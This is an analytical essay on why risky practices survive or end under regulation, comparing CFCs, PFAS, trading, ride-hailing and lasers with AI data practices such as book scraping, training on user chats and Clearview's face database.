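General Motors' laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a non-toxic gas for refrigerators. Their use later spread to aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a theory that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the response of DuPont, which owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for better science and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

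Consumers turned against CFC aerosols before governments did. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave them up in 1975 and other companies followed, before the US government banned most of them in 1978. Consumer pressure then faded, and by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve production by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

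The practice ended almost completely. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) report unexpected new emissions of several CFCs in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*. The treaty also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products. Governments usually exempt a practice because too many people depend on it, but here they assumed that only 0.5 percent of the chemicals would escape, too little to matter. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) instead project 3.6 percent, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

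### PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly ever break down. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s, in non-stick pans, fabrics, food packaging and firefighting foam.

The date when the harm from PFAS became known depends on whose knowledge counts. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal industry documents with the published research. By 1970 companies had evidence that PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled", about forty years before public health researchers established the harm. The documents contain evidence that companies suppressed unfavourable results and misled the public about the science, but not that they paid for favourable studies. The collection comes from the lawyer who first successfully sued DuPont over PFAS, so it is not a fair sample of what the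 companies wrote, but it is enough to prove that they knew things outsiders did not.

Grandjean (2018), in *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health*, traces what happened to individual findings about PFAS. A 1978 study for the industry found damage to the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes of monkeys given PFOA, one of the two best-known PFAS. The researchers abandoned a parallel study of the other, PFOS, because monkeys died at every dose. The EPA received the reports of both monkey studies in 2000. In 1992 a medical thesis linked PFOA to lower white blood cell counts in production workers, but no journal published the finding. Secrecy explains only part of the delay, because regulators ignored the monkey study for years after they received it.

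American manufacturers gave up PFOS in 2002 and PFOA by the end of 2015, largely under pressure from regulators and lawsuits. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, restricted PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019, with exceptions. The EPA's unenforceable advisory level for PFOA in drinking water fell from 400 parts per trillion in 2009 to 70 in 2016 and 0.004 in 2022. The agency set its first enforceable limits in 2024, but these bind water suppliers, not the companies that make or use the chemicals. PFOS and PFOA therefore count as "removed", with exceptions. Most countries still don't regulate most other PFAS, so it would be premature to call those locked in.

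### High-frequency trading

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. The business became possible in the United States around 1998, when regulators allowed electronic exchanges, and grew quickly from about 2005. Its possible harm became widely known on 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9 percent and mostly recovered within the hour. Official investigators blamed one fund's large automated sale and said high-speed traders had made the fall worse.

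Within five weeks of the flash crash of May 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a narrow rule that halted trading for five minutes in any major share whose price moved 10 percent in five minutes. Germany required high-frequency traders to hold a licence from 2013, and the European Union required licences and software tests from 2018. A committee of the European Parliament had wanted every order to stay open for at least half a second, which would have ended high-frequency trading in its existing form. Exchanges, which earn fees from the traders, lobbied against the proposal, and the final law did not include it.

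Traders in Europe now pay for licences, testing and safeguards, but they trade as fast as ever. The right code for Europe is probably "continued under real conditions". A stricter judge could code it as lock-in, on the grounds that the conditions barely change how the traders operate.

### Ride-hailing

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010, and within months regulators ordered it to stop operating without a taxi licence. In 2012 Lyft and then Uber let people carry passengers in their own cars. City officials and taxi companies immediately complained about insurance and driver vetting. California's regulator made the practice legal in 2013, provided the companies checked drivers' records and carried insurance, and most other states did much the same.

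UberPop, Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, did not survive in several European countries. Courts in Spain and Germany ruled against it, and Uber withdrew it from France in 2015 after taxi drivers' protests and a new law. Uber continued to operate in France with licensed drivers.

A second practice, treating drivers as independent contractors with no right to a minimum wage or sick pay, is the clearest example of lock-in among these cases. A California law that took effect in January 2020 would have made most drivers employees. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves, and about 59 percent of voters approved it that November. Britain's Supreme Court ruled against Uber in 2021, and the company began paying its British drivers a minimum wage and holiday pay.

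### Blinding laser weapons

By the 1980s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross also campaigned for one. In 1995 a Chinese company offered such a weapon for export. That October, governments added a protocol to an existing weapons treaty to forbid lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States cancelled a laser programme at about the same time.

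No army has openly fielded blinding lasers since the protocol banned them, so the outcome is "removed". The protocol still permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors. Armies gave up little, because they had few blinding lasers and had other ways to fight, so the ban is weak evidence about bans on things that armies badly want.

### Coding the cases

The table classifies each practice by the features that come up most often in arguments about lock-in. The ride-hailing entry covers the treatment of drivers in California.

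| Practice | Producers | Substitute | Copies or residues persist | Dependent users | Organised opposition to the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol in cars | Few additive makers | Yes, from the 1920s | Yes, in soil | Nearly all motorists | Additive makers, to the end | Removed |
| CFCs | Few | Yes, at 5–10 times the price | Yes, in the air | Most households, indirectly | Producers, until 1986 | Removed |
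| PFAS | Few large ones | Only for some uses | Yes, in water and blood | Most households, mostly unaware | Producers | Two chemicals removed; gap open for most others |
| High-frequency trading | Many firms | Yes, slower trading | No | Trading firms and exchanges | Trading firms and exchanges | Continued under real conditions |
| Ride-hailing drivers as contractors | Few | Yes, employment | No | Millions of riders and drivers | Companies, with voters' support | Exempt |
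| Blinding lasers | Very few | Yes, other weapons | No | Almost none | Little | Removed |

Three popular explanations for why practices survive regulation or disappear do not fit these cases. Having few producers does not predict removal, because a few companies also dominate PFAS and ride-hailing, which survived. Having many dependent users does not predict survival, because leaded petrol had the most and was still removed. Leaving lasting residues does not predict either outcome, because some practices that left them were removed and others survived.

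Whether a substitute exists matters less than whether the industry wants to switch to it. Tests before 1925 had found that blending alcohol into petrol also prevented knocking, but Ethyl's owners could earn more from lead. Half a century later, carmakers needed lead-free petrol to protect their catalytic converters, so the lead-additive maker Octel faced opposition from a more powerful industry.

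Practices ended where producers stopped resisting or had never resisted much. They mostly survived where producers stayed united, except for leaded petrol, where the carmakers changed sides. Le Menestrel and Rode found a similar pattern in a larger collection of cases in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* Companies nearly always expected to profit by carrying on. In the exceptions, the practice hurt people who had their own businesses to defend, such as the oyster farmers of Arcachon in France, who backed limits on a toxic boat paint. Taxi drivers were also defending their business, and they won in Paris but lost in San Francisco.

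None of this is strong evidence. If a coin toss gave each of the six practices a "yes" or "no" on some meaningless feature, the answers would perfectly separate the three clear removals from the other three, in one direction or the other, 2 times in 64. Someone who tried twenty such features would have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that did this. Anyone who codes "organised opposition" already knowing the outcome will also tend to see more of it where the practice survived. Even if the six were a random sample, one clear lock-in would fit a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent.

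### Why CFCs ended and most PFAS did not

DuPont's incentives can explain much of the difference, but its character cannot, because it was a leading producer of both. After the aerosol ban, it had more CFC factories than the market needed, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for over a decade. Its chemists had already identified possible replacements, but these would cost five to ten times as much, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. The gas was such a small part of a refrigerator's price that customers could afford the increase once they had no alternative. A worldwide limit would therefore improve a poor business for the major producers, of which there were fewer than half a dozen.

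DuPont's managers, however, said they had followed the science. The timing weakens that claim, since the company backed an international limit in 1986, before aircraft measurements in 1987 tied chlorine to the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that, besides profit, public alarm and the threat of stricter US rules were necessary. DuPont's position statement mentions trade and fairness between countries as reasons for a treaty, which is consistent with its European rivals having kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the American ban.

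PFAS had few of these advantages. DuPont paid about $16 million to settle a 2004 EPA case over its failure to report what it knew. This was a small expense, since PFOA alone brought the company about $1 billion a year. Outside scientists had published the CFC theory in *Nature*, where anyone could check it, but much of the early evidence on PFAS was in company files.

The chemistry also made rules harder to write. Hansen, Bunde and colleagues (2024), in *Late lessons from early warnings on PFAS*, attribute much of the delay to laws that require regulators to assess one substance at a time. They add that many uses are hard to replace, and that regulators gave too little weight to the chemicals' persistence, which could have served as a warning before there was proof of harm. Producers replaced PFOS and PFOA with related chemicals that few people had tested. CFCs had similar replacement problems,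 first with HCFCs, which also damage ozone, and then with HFCs, which warm the climate. But the Montreal Protocol had a standing procedure for adding substances, and its members are now phasing out HCFCs and cutting HFCs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

DuPont planned to sell electronics manufacturers a new cleaning fluid, but once a ban looked certain, they switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so that it needed no cleaning. Estimates of reversal cost that producers make before a rule arrives will often be too high, because they leave out the substitutes that customers will find for themselves.

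### The cases that nobody writes about

Leaded petrol, CFCs and PFAS are famous because they did great damage. Most of the chemicals and gadgets that worried people in the same decades are little known because somebody stopped them early or they failed on their own. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, caused alarm about secret filming in 2013, and some bars banned people wearing it. Google ended sales to the public in January 2015, before legislators had done much about it. Few people would think of Google Glass as a precedent, since nothing much happened.

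Forgetting of this kind can greatly distort a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. Suppose 20 of 100 risky practices became locked in, and historians wrote about half of those 20 and about one in ten of the other 80. The literature would then contain 10 lock-ins and 8 other cases, and even a careful reader who counted them would put the rate at 56 percent instead of 20. Reading more would not correct the estimate, because historians never wrote about the missing cases.

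The same problem affects conclusions about causes. Even if every well-known lock-in involved a powerful lobby, lobbying may not have been decisive, because most of the forgotten practices may also have had lobbies that lost.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, probably the best-known collection of such histories, had this flaw in its first volume, where every case was a failure to act. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined the opposite mistake, needless regulation. It reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. To count as a false alarm, a case needed a government measure against a suspected risk and later evidence giving at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist. Four cases met this test: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation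 and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still uncertain.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their numbers don't support so broad a conclusion. The 88 cases came mostly from a few books and articles arguing against regulation, so they show that the critics chose bad examples, not how often precaution is unnecessary. The standard of proof also excluded every uncertain case. No one counted the practices that an early rule ended with little difficulty. This is the most important omission for lock-in, because neither critics nor supporters of regulation would have listed those practices.

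### A fairer set of cases

Hansen and Tickner's method is still worth copying because they wrote down their definition, applied it to every case on the list and published their reasons for rejecting cases. To measure lock-in, a forecaster would need a list compiled before the outcomes were known.

One possible source of cases is the catalogue of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced about 750 studies. Its staff chose subjects because legislators were worried or curious about them, without knowing how things would turn out. A forecaster could draw 60 studies at random, identify the main practice in each, and use the three-way test to classify its outcome 20 years later. Practices that disappeared without regulation would get a fourth code. Those still without a rule would stay in the sample as open cases, because leaving them out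 would bias the result towards practices that were settled quickly.

One person should code each practice's features (its producers, substitutes and users) from the original study alone, and someone else should look up the outcome, so that the outcome cannot influence the coding. If 15 of the 60 practices were locked in, the rate would be 25 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 16 to 37 percent. That range is wide, but much narrower than six famous cases could give. The catalogue would miss practices that never came to Congress's attention and would favour American ones, so the rate would need adjusting before anyone applied it to Europe or China.

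### What carries over to software

The struggle over who gains from a change carries over best to AI. High-frequency trading and ride-hailing are software businesses, and their outcomes depended on organised interests as much as those of the chemicals did. A forecaster can ask which large companies would make more money if a given AI practice ended. For scraping, these might be publishers with archives to license, or developers who have already paid for their data.

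Software companies can also use their products to appeal to users for political support, which Octel could not do. In 2015 Uber added a feature to its New York app that showed passengers how long they might wait if the city capped the number of cars. The city dropped the plan and did not pass a cap until 2018. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could do something similar, so the number of users may matter more for software than it did for petrol.

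AI developers, like PFAS manufacturers, can know about harm before outsiders do because they are the first to see how their own products behave. A forecaster who counts only published evidence could therefore misdate the harm by years, as happened with PFAS. Regulating a large family of products one member at a time is also difficult with AI, since a developer can replace a restricted model with a similar one faster than a chemical company can build a plant.

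Within days, a company can change a service that runs on its own servers, without the delays of replacing physical equipment. New Zealand waited for its refinery, and owners of old refrigerators needed CFCs for years after the ban, but UberPop ended in France almost as soon as Uber decided to end it. Rules on services of this kind can work quickly if the company obeys.

Regulators also have no way to measure AI training from outside. Scientists could detect forbidden CFC production in the air, and *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* puts one unexplained increase at about 13,000 tonnes a year. To find out whether a model was trained on forbidden data, an inspector would need access to the company's records or an employee willing to talk.

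The biggest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is in what they leave behind. Lead in the soil harms people, but it does not multiply, and motorists cannot put it back into their fuel. A copied model file works as well as the original and can be copied again at almost no cost. For the same reason, having few producers makes a practice less easy to end in AI. DuPont and its few rivals could end most CFC production because making the gas took a chemical plant. But a practice that begins with three AI companies can spread to thousands of people as soon as one of them publishes its model file.

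## Data practices: scraping, training on user chats and face databases

AI companies train on data that people published or typed for other purposes, such as novels, chatbot questions and holiday photographs. Companies built products on all three before any court had ruled on it, and the rules that followed have had different effects. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. Chatbot companies mostly had to add a setting that lets users refuse to have their chats used for training. Clearview AI, which sells police searches of scraped face photographs, has ignored about €100 million in European fines.

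### Books and web pages

The non-profit Common Crawl has published free copies of web pages since around 2008, and these made up more than half of the training mix for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. In the same year EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released The Pile, a public text collection that included pirated e-books and YouTube subtitles. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that Meta trained on The Pile and that NVIDIA, Apple and Anthropic allegedly did too. Programmers sued over training on their public code in November 2022, and authors first sued OpenAI in June 2023. By then every leading developer was training on scraped text.

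US law was still unsettled in November 2026 on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, Williams found. Two trial rulings from June 2025 show where judges disagree. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy and scan printed books, but not to download and keep more than seven million pirated copies. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing it had brought too little evidence. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful because machine-written books could flood the market for the originals, which indicates what later plaintiffs would need to prove.

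In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, whose product answered lawyers' questions with relevant passages from court opinions and so competed directly with the service whose text it had used. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the ruling as denying fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. The judges took a narrower view, saying that the case did not concern generative AI. If other courts adopt Mills's reading, each licence that a developer signs will make unlicensed copying harder to defend. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, would then weaken the defence of developers who copy other newspapers without paying.

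The next large test is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a group of suits by newspapers and authors in a New York federal court. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, describes it in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) as the most important opportunity so far to resolve the dispute. In a new suit filed in October 2026, Canadian news publishers accused Anthropic of bypassing technical barriers as well as copying, Mills reports.

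### What $1.5 billion bought

The *Bartz* settlement of September 2025 covered 482,460 books at about $3,100 each. The court approved it in July 2026, according to Mills. US law sets damages at between $750 and $150,000 for each knowingly infringed work, so losing at trial could in theory have cost up to $72 billion. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain any model, and it received no licence for future training.

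Anthropic's revenue was running at just over $5 billion a year in August 2025, and investors valued the company at $183 billion the next month. The settlement therefore cost about 30 percent of a year's revenue but less than 1 percent of the company's value. These ratios indicate that the company could survive the payment, but whether the conduct will continue depends on what the lawful alternative costs.

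If a second-hand book costs $20 to buy and scan, Anthropic could have bought and scanned one copy of every book in the settlement for about $10 million, a practice Alsup had approved. The settlement cost it about 150 times as much. Developers now have a strong reason to stop using pirate libraries, and most will probably do so even if no appeals court ever rules on the issue.

The same comparison gives the opposite result for web pages, because they have no second-hand market and negotiating a licence with a small site would often cost more than its text is worth. A developer that had to pay $1.5 billion every few years might treat it as a running cost and keep scraping. Repeated settlements that don't change what developers do would suggest that a practice is locked in. If the practice has a cheap substitute, a single large settlement is closer to a sign that developers will drop it.

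### European rules and their exemptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved the rights. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may copy works even if the owner has reserved the rights. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for honouring these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

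Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's guidelines also excuse them from retraining or unlearning where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, as long as they disclose and justify the omission. This grandfathering protects the copies developers made before the rule as well as the products they had already launched.

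Courts in Germany and Britain disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works used to train it, though neither ruling was final. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable over nine German songs because its models had memorised the lyrics and could repeat them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used to train it. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Developers can therefore avoid British copyright law on training by training their models elsewhere.

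How much a model memorises seems to vary from book to book. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested whether models would continue a passage word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short extracts at least half the time, but far less of most other books. Famous writers, whose works appear many times in scraped text, therefore have a stronger copyright claim than obscure writers, although obscure writers are less able to negotiate a licence.

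### The case for free access to public text

CCIA argues that training on copyrighted material is fair use. The usual argument is that a model learns patterns of language from a text and does not sell the text, and that this is similar to Google's lawful scanning of millions of books to make them searchable. American courts have also been reluctant to let website owners decide who may read public pages. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the federal law against computer intrusion.

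Open researchers also argue that universities, archives and volunteer groups such as EleutherAI cannot pay what News Corp charges. A duty to license all training data might leave only a few rich developers able to train models, and those developers might support the duty for that reason. This is a serious argument against a broad rule, although a research exemption like Europe's would address much of it.

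OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee in January 2024 that no one could train the leading models of the time without copyrighted material. Producers tend to overestimate the cost of a ban, as makers of CFCs did, so this claim needed a test. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or openly licensed. The small models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of similar size from 2023. Such text is therefore enough for a decent small model, but forecasters most need to know how much a leading developer would lose by relying on it, and no one has measured that.

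### Site owners put up barriers

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined about 14,000 websites that supply common training collections. In a single year, sites holding at least 5 percent of the text in one collection, C4, barred AI crawlers entirely. Among the best-maintained and most important sources, the share was at least 28 percent. News organisations moved fastest, and by the end of 2023, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism.

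In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. This probably matters more than the number of sites that block crawlers on their own, because small sites rarely edit robots.txt.

Compliance with robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit, is voluntary. TollBit, a company that charges AI crawlers on behalf of publishers, found that the share of AI crawler visits that ignored the file rose from 3.3 percent in late 2024 to about 13 percent by March 2025. TollBit profits from alarm about crawlers, but its figures imply that most visits still complied. In December 2025 a New York judge rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that ignoring robots.txt amounts to bypassing a technical access control, so American site owners have little legal recourse when a crawler ignores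 it.

Blocking also comes too late for text that developers already hold. C4 dates from 2019, and anyone who downloaded it can still train on pages whose owners have since objected. More blocking means new text will cost more, and it may also strengthen the companies that collected the old text first.

### Conversations with chatbots

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and OpenAI used people's conversations to improve its models unless they asked it not to. Four months later, Italy's privacy regulator made the first official challenge by temporarily halting the service. In April 2023 OpenAI added a setting that let any user switch training off.

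The practice has since spread to developers that had avoided it. Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default until August 2025, when it asked users to accept new terms with permission to train on their chats already switched on. It keeps chats for up to five years if users leave the permission on, and for 30 days if they refuse. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely.

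Default settings largely determine how many people consent to the use of their data. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people whether researchers could contact them about further health surveys. When people had to tick a box to agree, 48 percent agreed, compared with 96 percent when they had to tick a box to refuse. If chatbot users behave similarly, an opt-out will leave most conversations available for training, but outsiders cannot check this because developers do not routinely publish the share of users who refuse.

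In Europe, general privacy law applied from the start. Companies must have a legal basis for using personal data, and in December 2024 the board of EU privacy regulators accepted that a developer's "legitimate interest" might be enough, depending on the case. Meta had delayed training on Europeans' data in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected. It resumed in Britain that September with a simpler objection form, without the regulator's formal approval. In May 2025 it went ahead in the EU with adults' public posts and their exchanges with its assistant, after notifying users and offering an objection form, and a Cologne court refused to stop it. Privacy law delayed Meta's training in the EU by roughly a year, but Meta could still use people's data unless they objected.

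The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct, warned in February 2024 that companies might break the law if they quietly rewrote their terms to allow training on user data. A company that announces the change runs little legal risk.

It would be technically easy for developers to stop training on user chats. The same developers promise business customers not to train on their data by default, so the systems for keeping chats out already exist. Business customers get this promise because they have lawyers and can take their money elsewhere. Consumers each lose very little and lack that leverage, so the practice will probably last unless a legislature requires consent, and end quickly if one does.

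### Clearview's photographs

Clearview, a New York start-up, copies photographs from public websites and social media and converts each face into a set of numbers describing its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friendships, religion or politics, as Judge Hamilton notes in a July 2026 appeals ruling, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

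The *New York Times* exposed Clearview AI in January 2020. By May 2020, individuals had complained to a European regulator, according to PPC Land, and on 27 May 2021 four campaign groups complained to five national regulators. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* notes that the company then claimed to have more than 3 billion facial images. The database had 50 billion by June 2024 and more than 60 billion by October 2025, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. It grew about twentyfold while regulators were ruling against the company.

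| Date | Authority | Decision | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | France | Order to stop | No reply |
| March 2022 | Italy | €20 million fine | Not paid |
| May 2022 | Britain | £7.5 million fine and enforcement notice | Appealed |
| May 2022 | Illinois court | Ban on most private customers, by settlement | Sells only to US government bodies and their contractors |
| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million fine and deletion order | Not paid |
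| October 2022 | France | €20 million fine, with a further penalty in 2023 | Not paid |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million fine and four orders | Not paid |

The Dutch orders, summarised in EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, carry further penalties for continuing violations. None of the EU decisions has visibly affected the database. According to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), this is because Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the Greek regulator's decision, nobody came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator never expected to get the money and imposed the maximum fine to shame the company.

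Clearview responds that it has no customers or premises in Europe and that European law does not cover it (Fortune, 2024). Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also said that deleting French residents was impossible because a photograph does not reveal citizenship. The company undermined this claim by telling Hamburg's regulator that it had deleted certain data and by letting Illinois residents opt out of its search results. It can clearly delete people who ask, but deleting a whole population that has not asked would be much harder without drastically shrinking the database.

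Regulators did better against Clearview's users. Sweden fined its police in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations that they would face penalties for using it. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping. Most European police forces have stopped using Clearview or never started, but American agencies can still search Europeans' faces. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face prison if they travelled to Europe.

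Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested the case in court. In 2023 a tribunal held that the regulator had no power over the company. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, ruling that working for foreign police does not put a company beyond British data law (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*). The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026. One issue is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour or only helps its customers do so. Privacy International argues that the appeal must fail if Clearview does the monitoring itself (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says that an order to delete its data could end the business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial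 recognition as monitoring*). Even if the regulator wins, the fine would go back to the first tribunal, and the regulator would still face the problem of collecting it from a company in New York.

### Why American law changed Clearview more

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before Clearview existed. The law requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to win the 2022 settlement that cut Clearview off from most private customers, which had included the department store Macy's. When new laws in other states, including Virginia and California, required an opt-out, Clearview either offered one there or left.

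Separate class actions nearly put Clearview out of business. Investment and government contracts dried up during the litigation, and a mediator testified that the company could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. The parties therefore agreed on a payment tied to 23 percent of Clearview's value, about $51.75 million on a January 2024 valuation. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago cancelled the settlement, which favoured residents of four states, because nobody had represented the people outside those states. They would have received one share each for every ten that went to an Illinois resident. The court saw no inherent problem with a deal that left Clearview's business practices unchanged, or with paying the class in what amounted to a stake in the company.

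The equity deal would have given the people whose faces Clearview had copied a financial interest in the company's expansion. All eight original class representatives refused to sign, and the lawyers replaced them with four who would.

Clearview's settlement was worth about three times its annual recurring revenue of $16 million but would have let it keep every photograph. Anthropic's settlement cost less than a third of a year's revenue and required it to destroy the files. Clearview paid none of its European fines, which totaled more than six times its revenue. A large penalty relative to revenue is therefore poor evidence that a company will remove the data. Forecasters should ask first whether anyone can collect the money and then whether the deal restricts what the company does.

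The US government has also come to depend on Clearview. In September 2025 its immigration enforcement agency gave the company a contract worth up to $9.2 million without competitive bidding, on the grounds that no other firm could supply the service. An agency that relies on a database is unlikely to support deleting it.

Illinois meanwhile softened its own law. Its Supreme Court had held in 2023 that damages could accrue with every scan, which the restaurant chain White Castle estimated might cost it $17 billion. In 2024, legislators limited each person to a single recovery. The limit also covers cases that were pending at the time, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Scanning had become routine in workplaces and shops, and legislators reduced the penalty to accommodate it. Companies still need consent,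 so scanning is not exempt, but a forecaster should watch for similar amendments after the first very large damages estimate.

### Taking data out of a trained model

Some ways of reversing a data practice are much harder than others. Deleting a stored dataset is the easiest, and Anthropic agreed to do this with its pirated books. The hosts of The Pile's pirated e-books removed them in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained, but copies had already spread. Deleting a dataset also doesn't change any model already trained on it.

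Retraining a model from scratch without the disputed data removes that data's influence completely. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating that training would cost around $62 million and take 16,000 chips about 80 days. A large developer could afford this once, but not for every complaint. It would make more sense to leave the data out of the next model, which the developer is going to train anyway. The cost of reversal therefore falls each time a developer replaces its models, provided it can do without the data.

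In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If there are 20 equal parts, removing one item means retraining a single model on a twentieth of the data. The method suits small classifiers but is a poor fit for large language models, which gain much of their ability from training on all the text together.

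Other researchers try to make a finished model forget specific material, which is called "unlearning". Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, adjusted a Meta model so that it no longer seemed to know the Harry Potter novels. This took about one chip-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models put through unlearning that preserved their general abilities still had about 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The figure rose to 83 percent when the researchers stored the models' parameters with fewer digits, a routine way to save memory. Present methods can stop a model from repeating a text in ordinary use, but they do not reliably remove the text from the model, and a court that ordered unlearning would struggle to check compliance.

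The harshest remedy is to destroy the model. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles, to delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, its first order of this kind. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures. It ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built on children's data in 2022, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models from its face-recognition system in 2023. These were small systems serving one company's purposes, and none of the orders took a general-purpose model away from millions of users.

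Regulators and courts probably have the legal power to order the deletion of a trained model. EU privacy regulators said in December 2024 that they could do so if a model was trained unlawfully, and the *New York Times* has asked the court to destroy OpenAI's models that contain its articles. A judge would have to weigh that request against the interests of everyone who relies on the models, and such reliance makes late rules harder to impose. Payment, or removing the articles from future training, is a much more likely remedy.

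### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace much of this to Congress never setting rules for the markets in web, social media and data-broker information, which grew for decades and now supply AI developers with training data. A government takes on regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other industries instead of passing laws that suit the new technology. The term is modeled on technical debt in software, where shortcuts make later changes harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would cover data and competition as well as safety testing. They think that rules for a few frontier AI companies would leave these older markets untouched.

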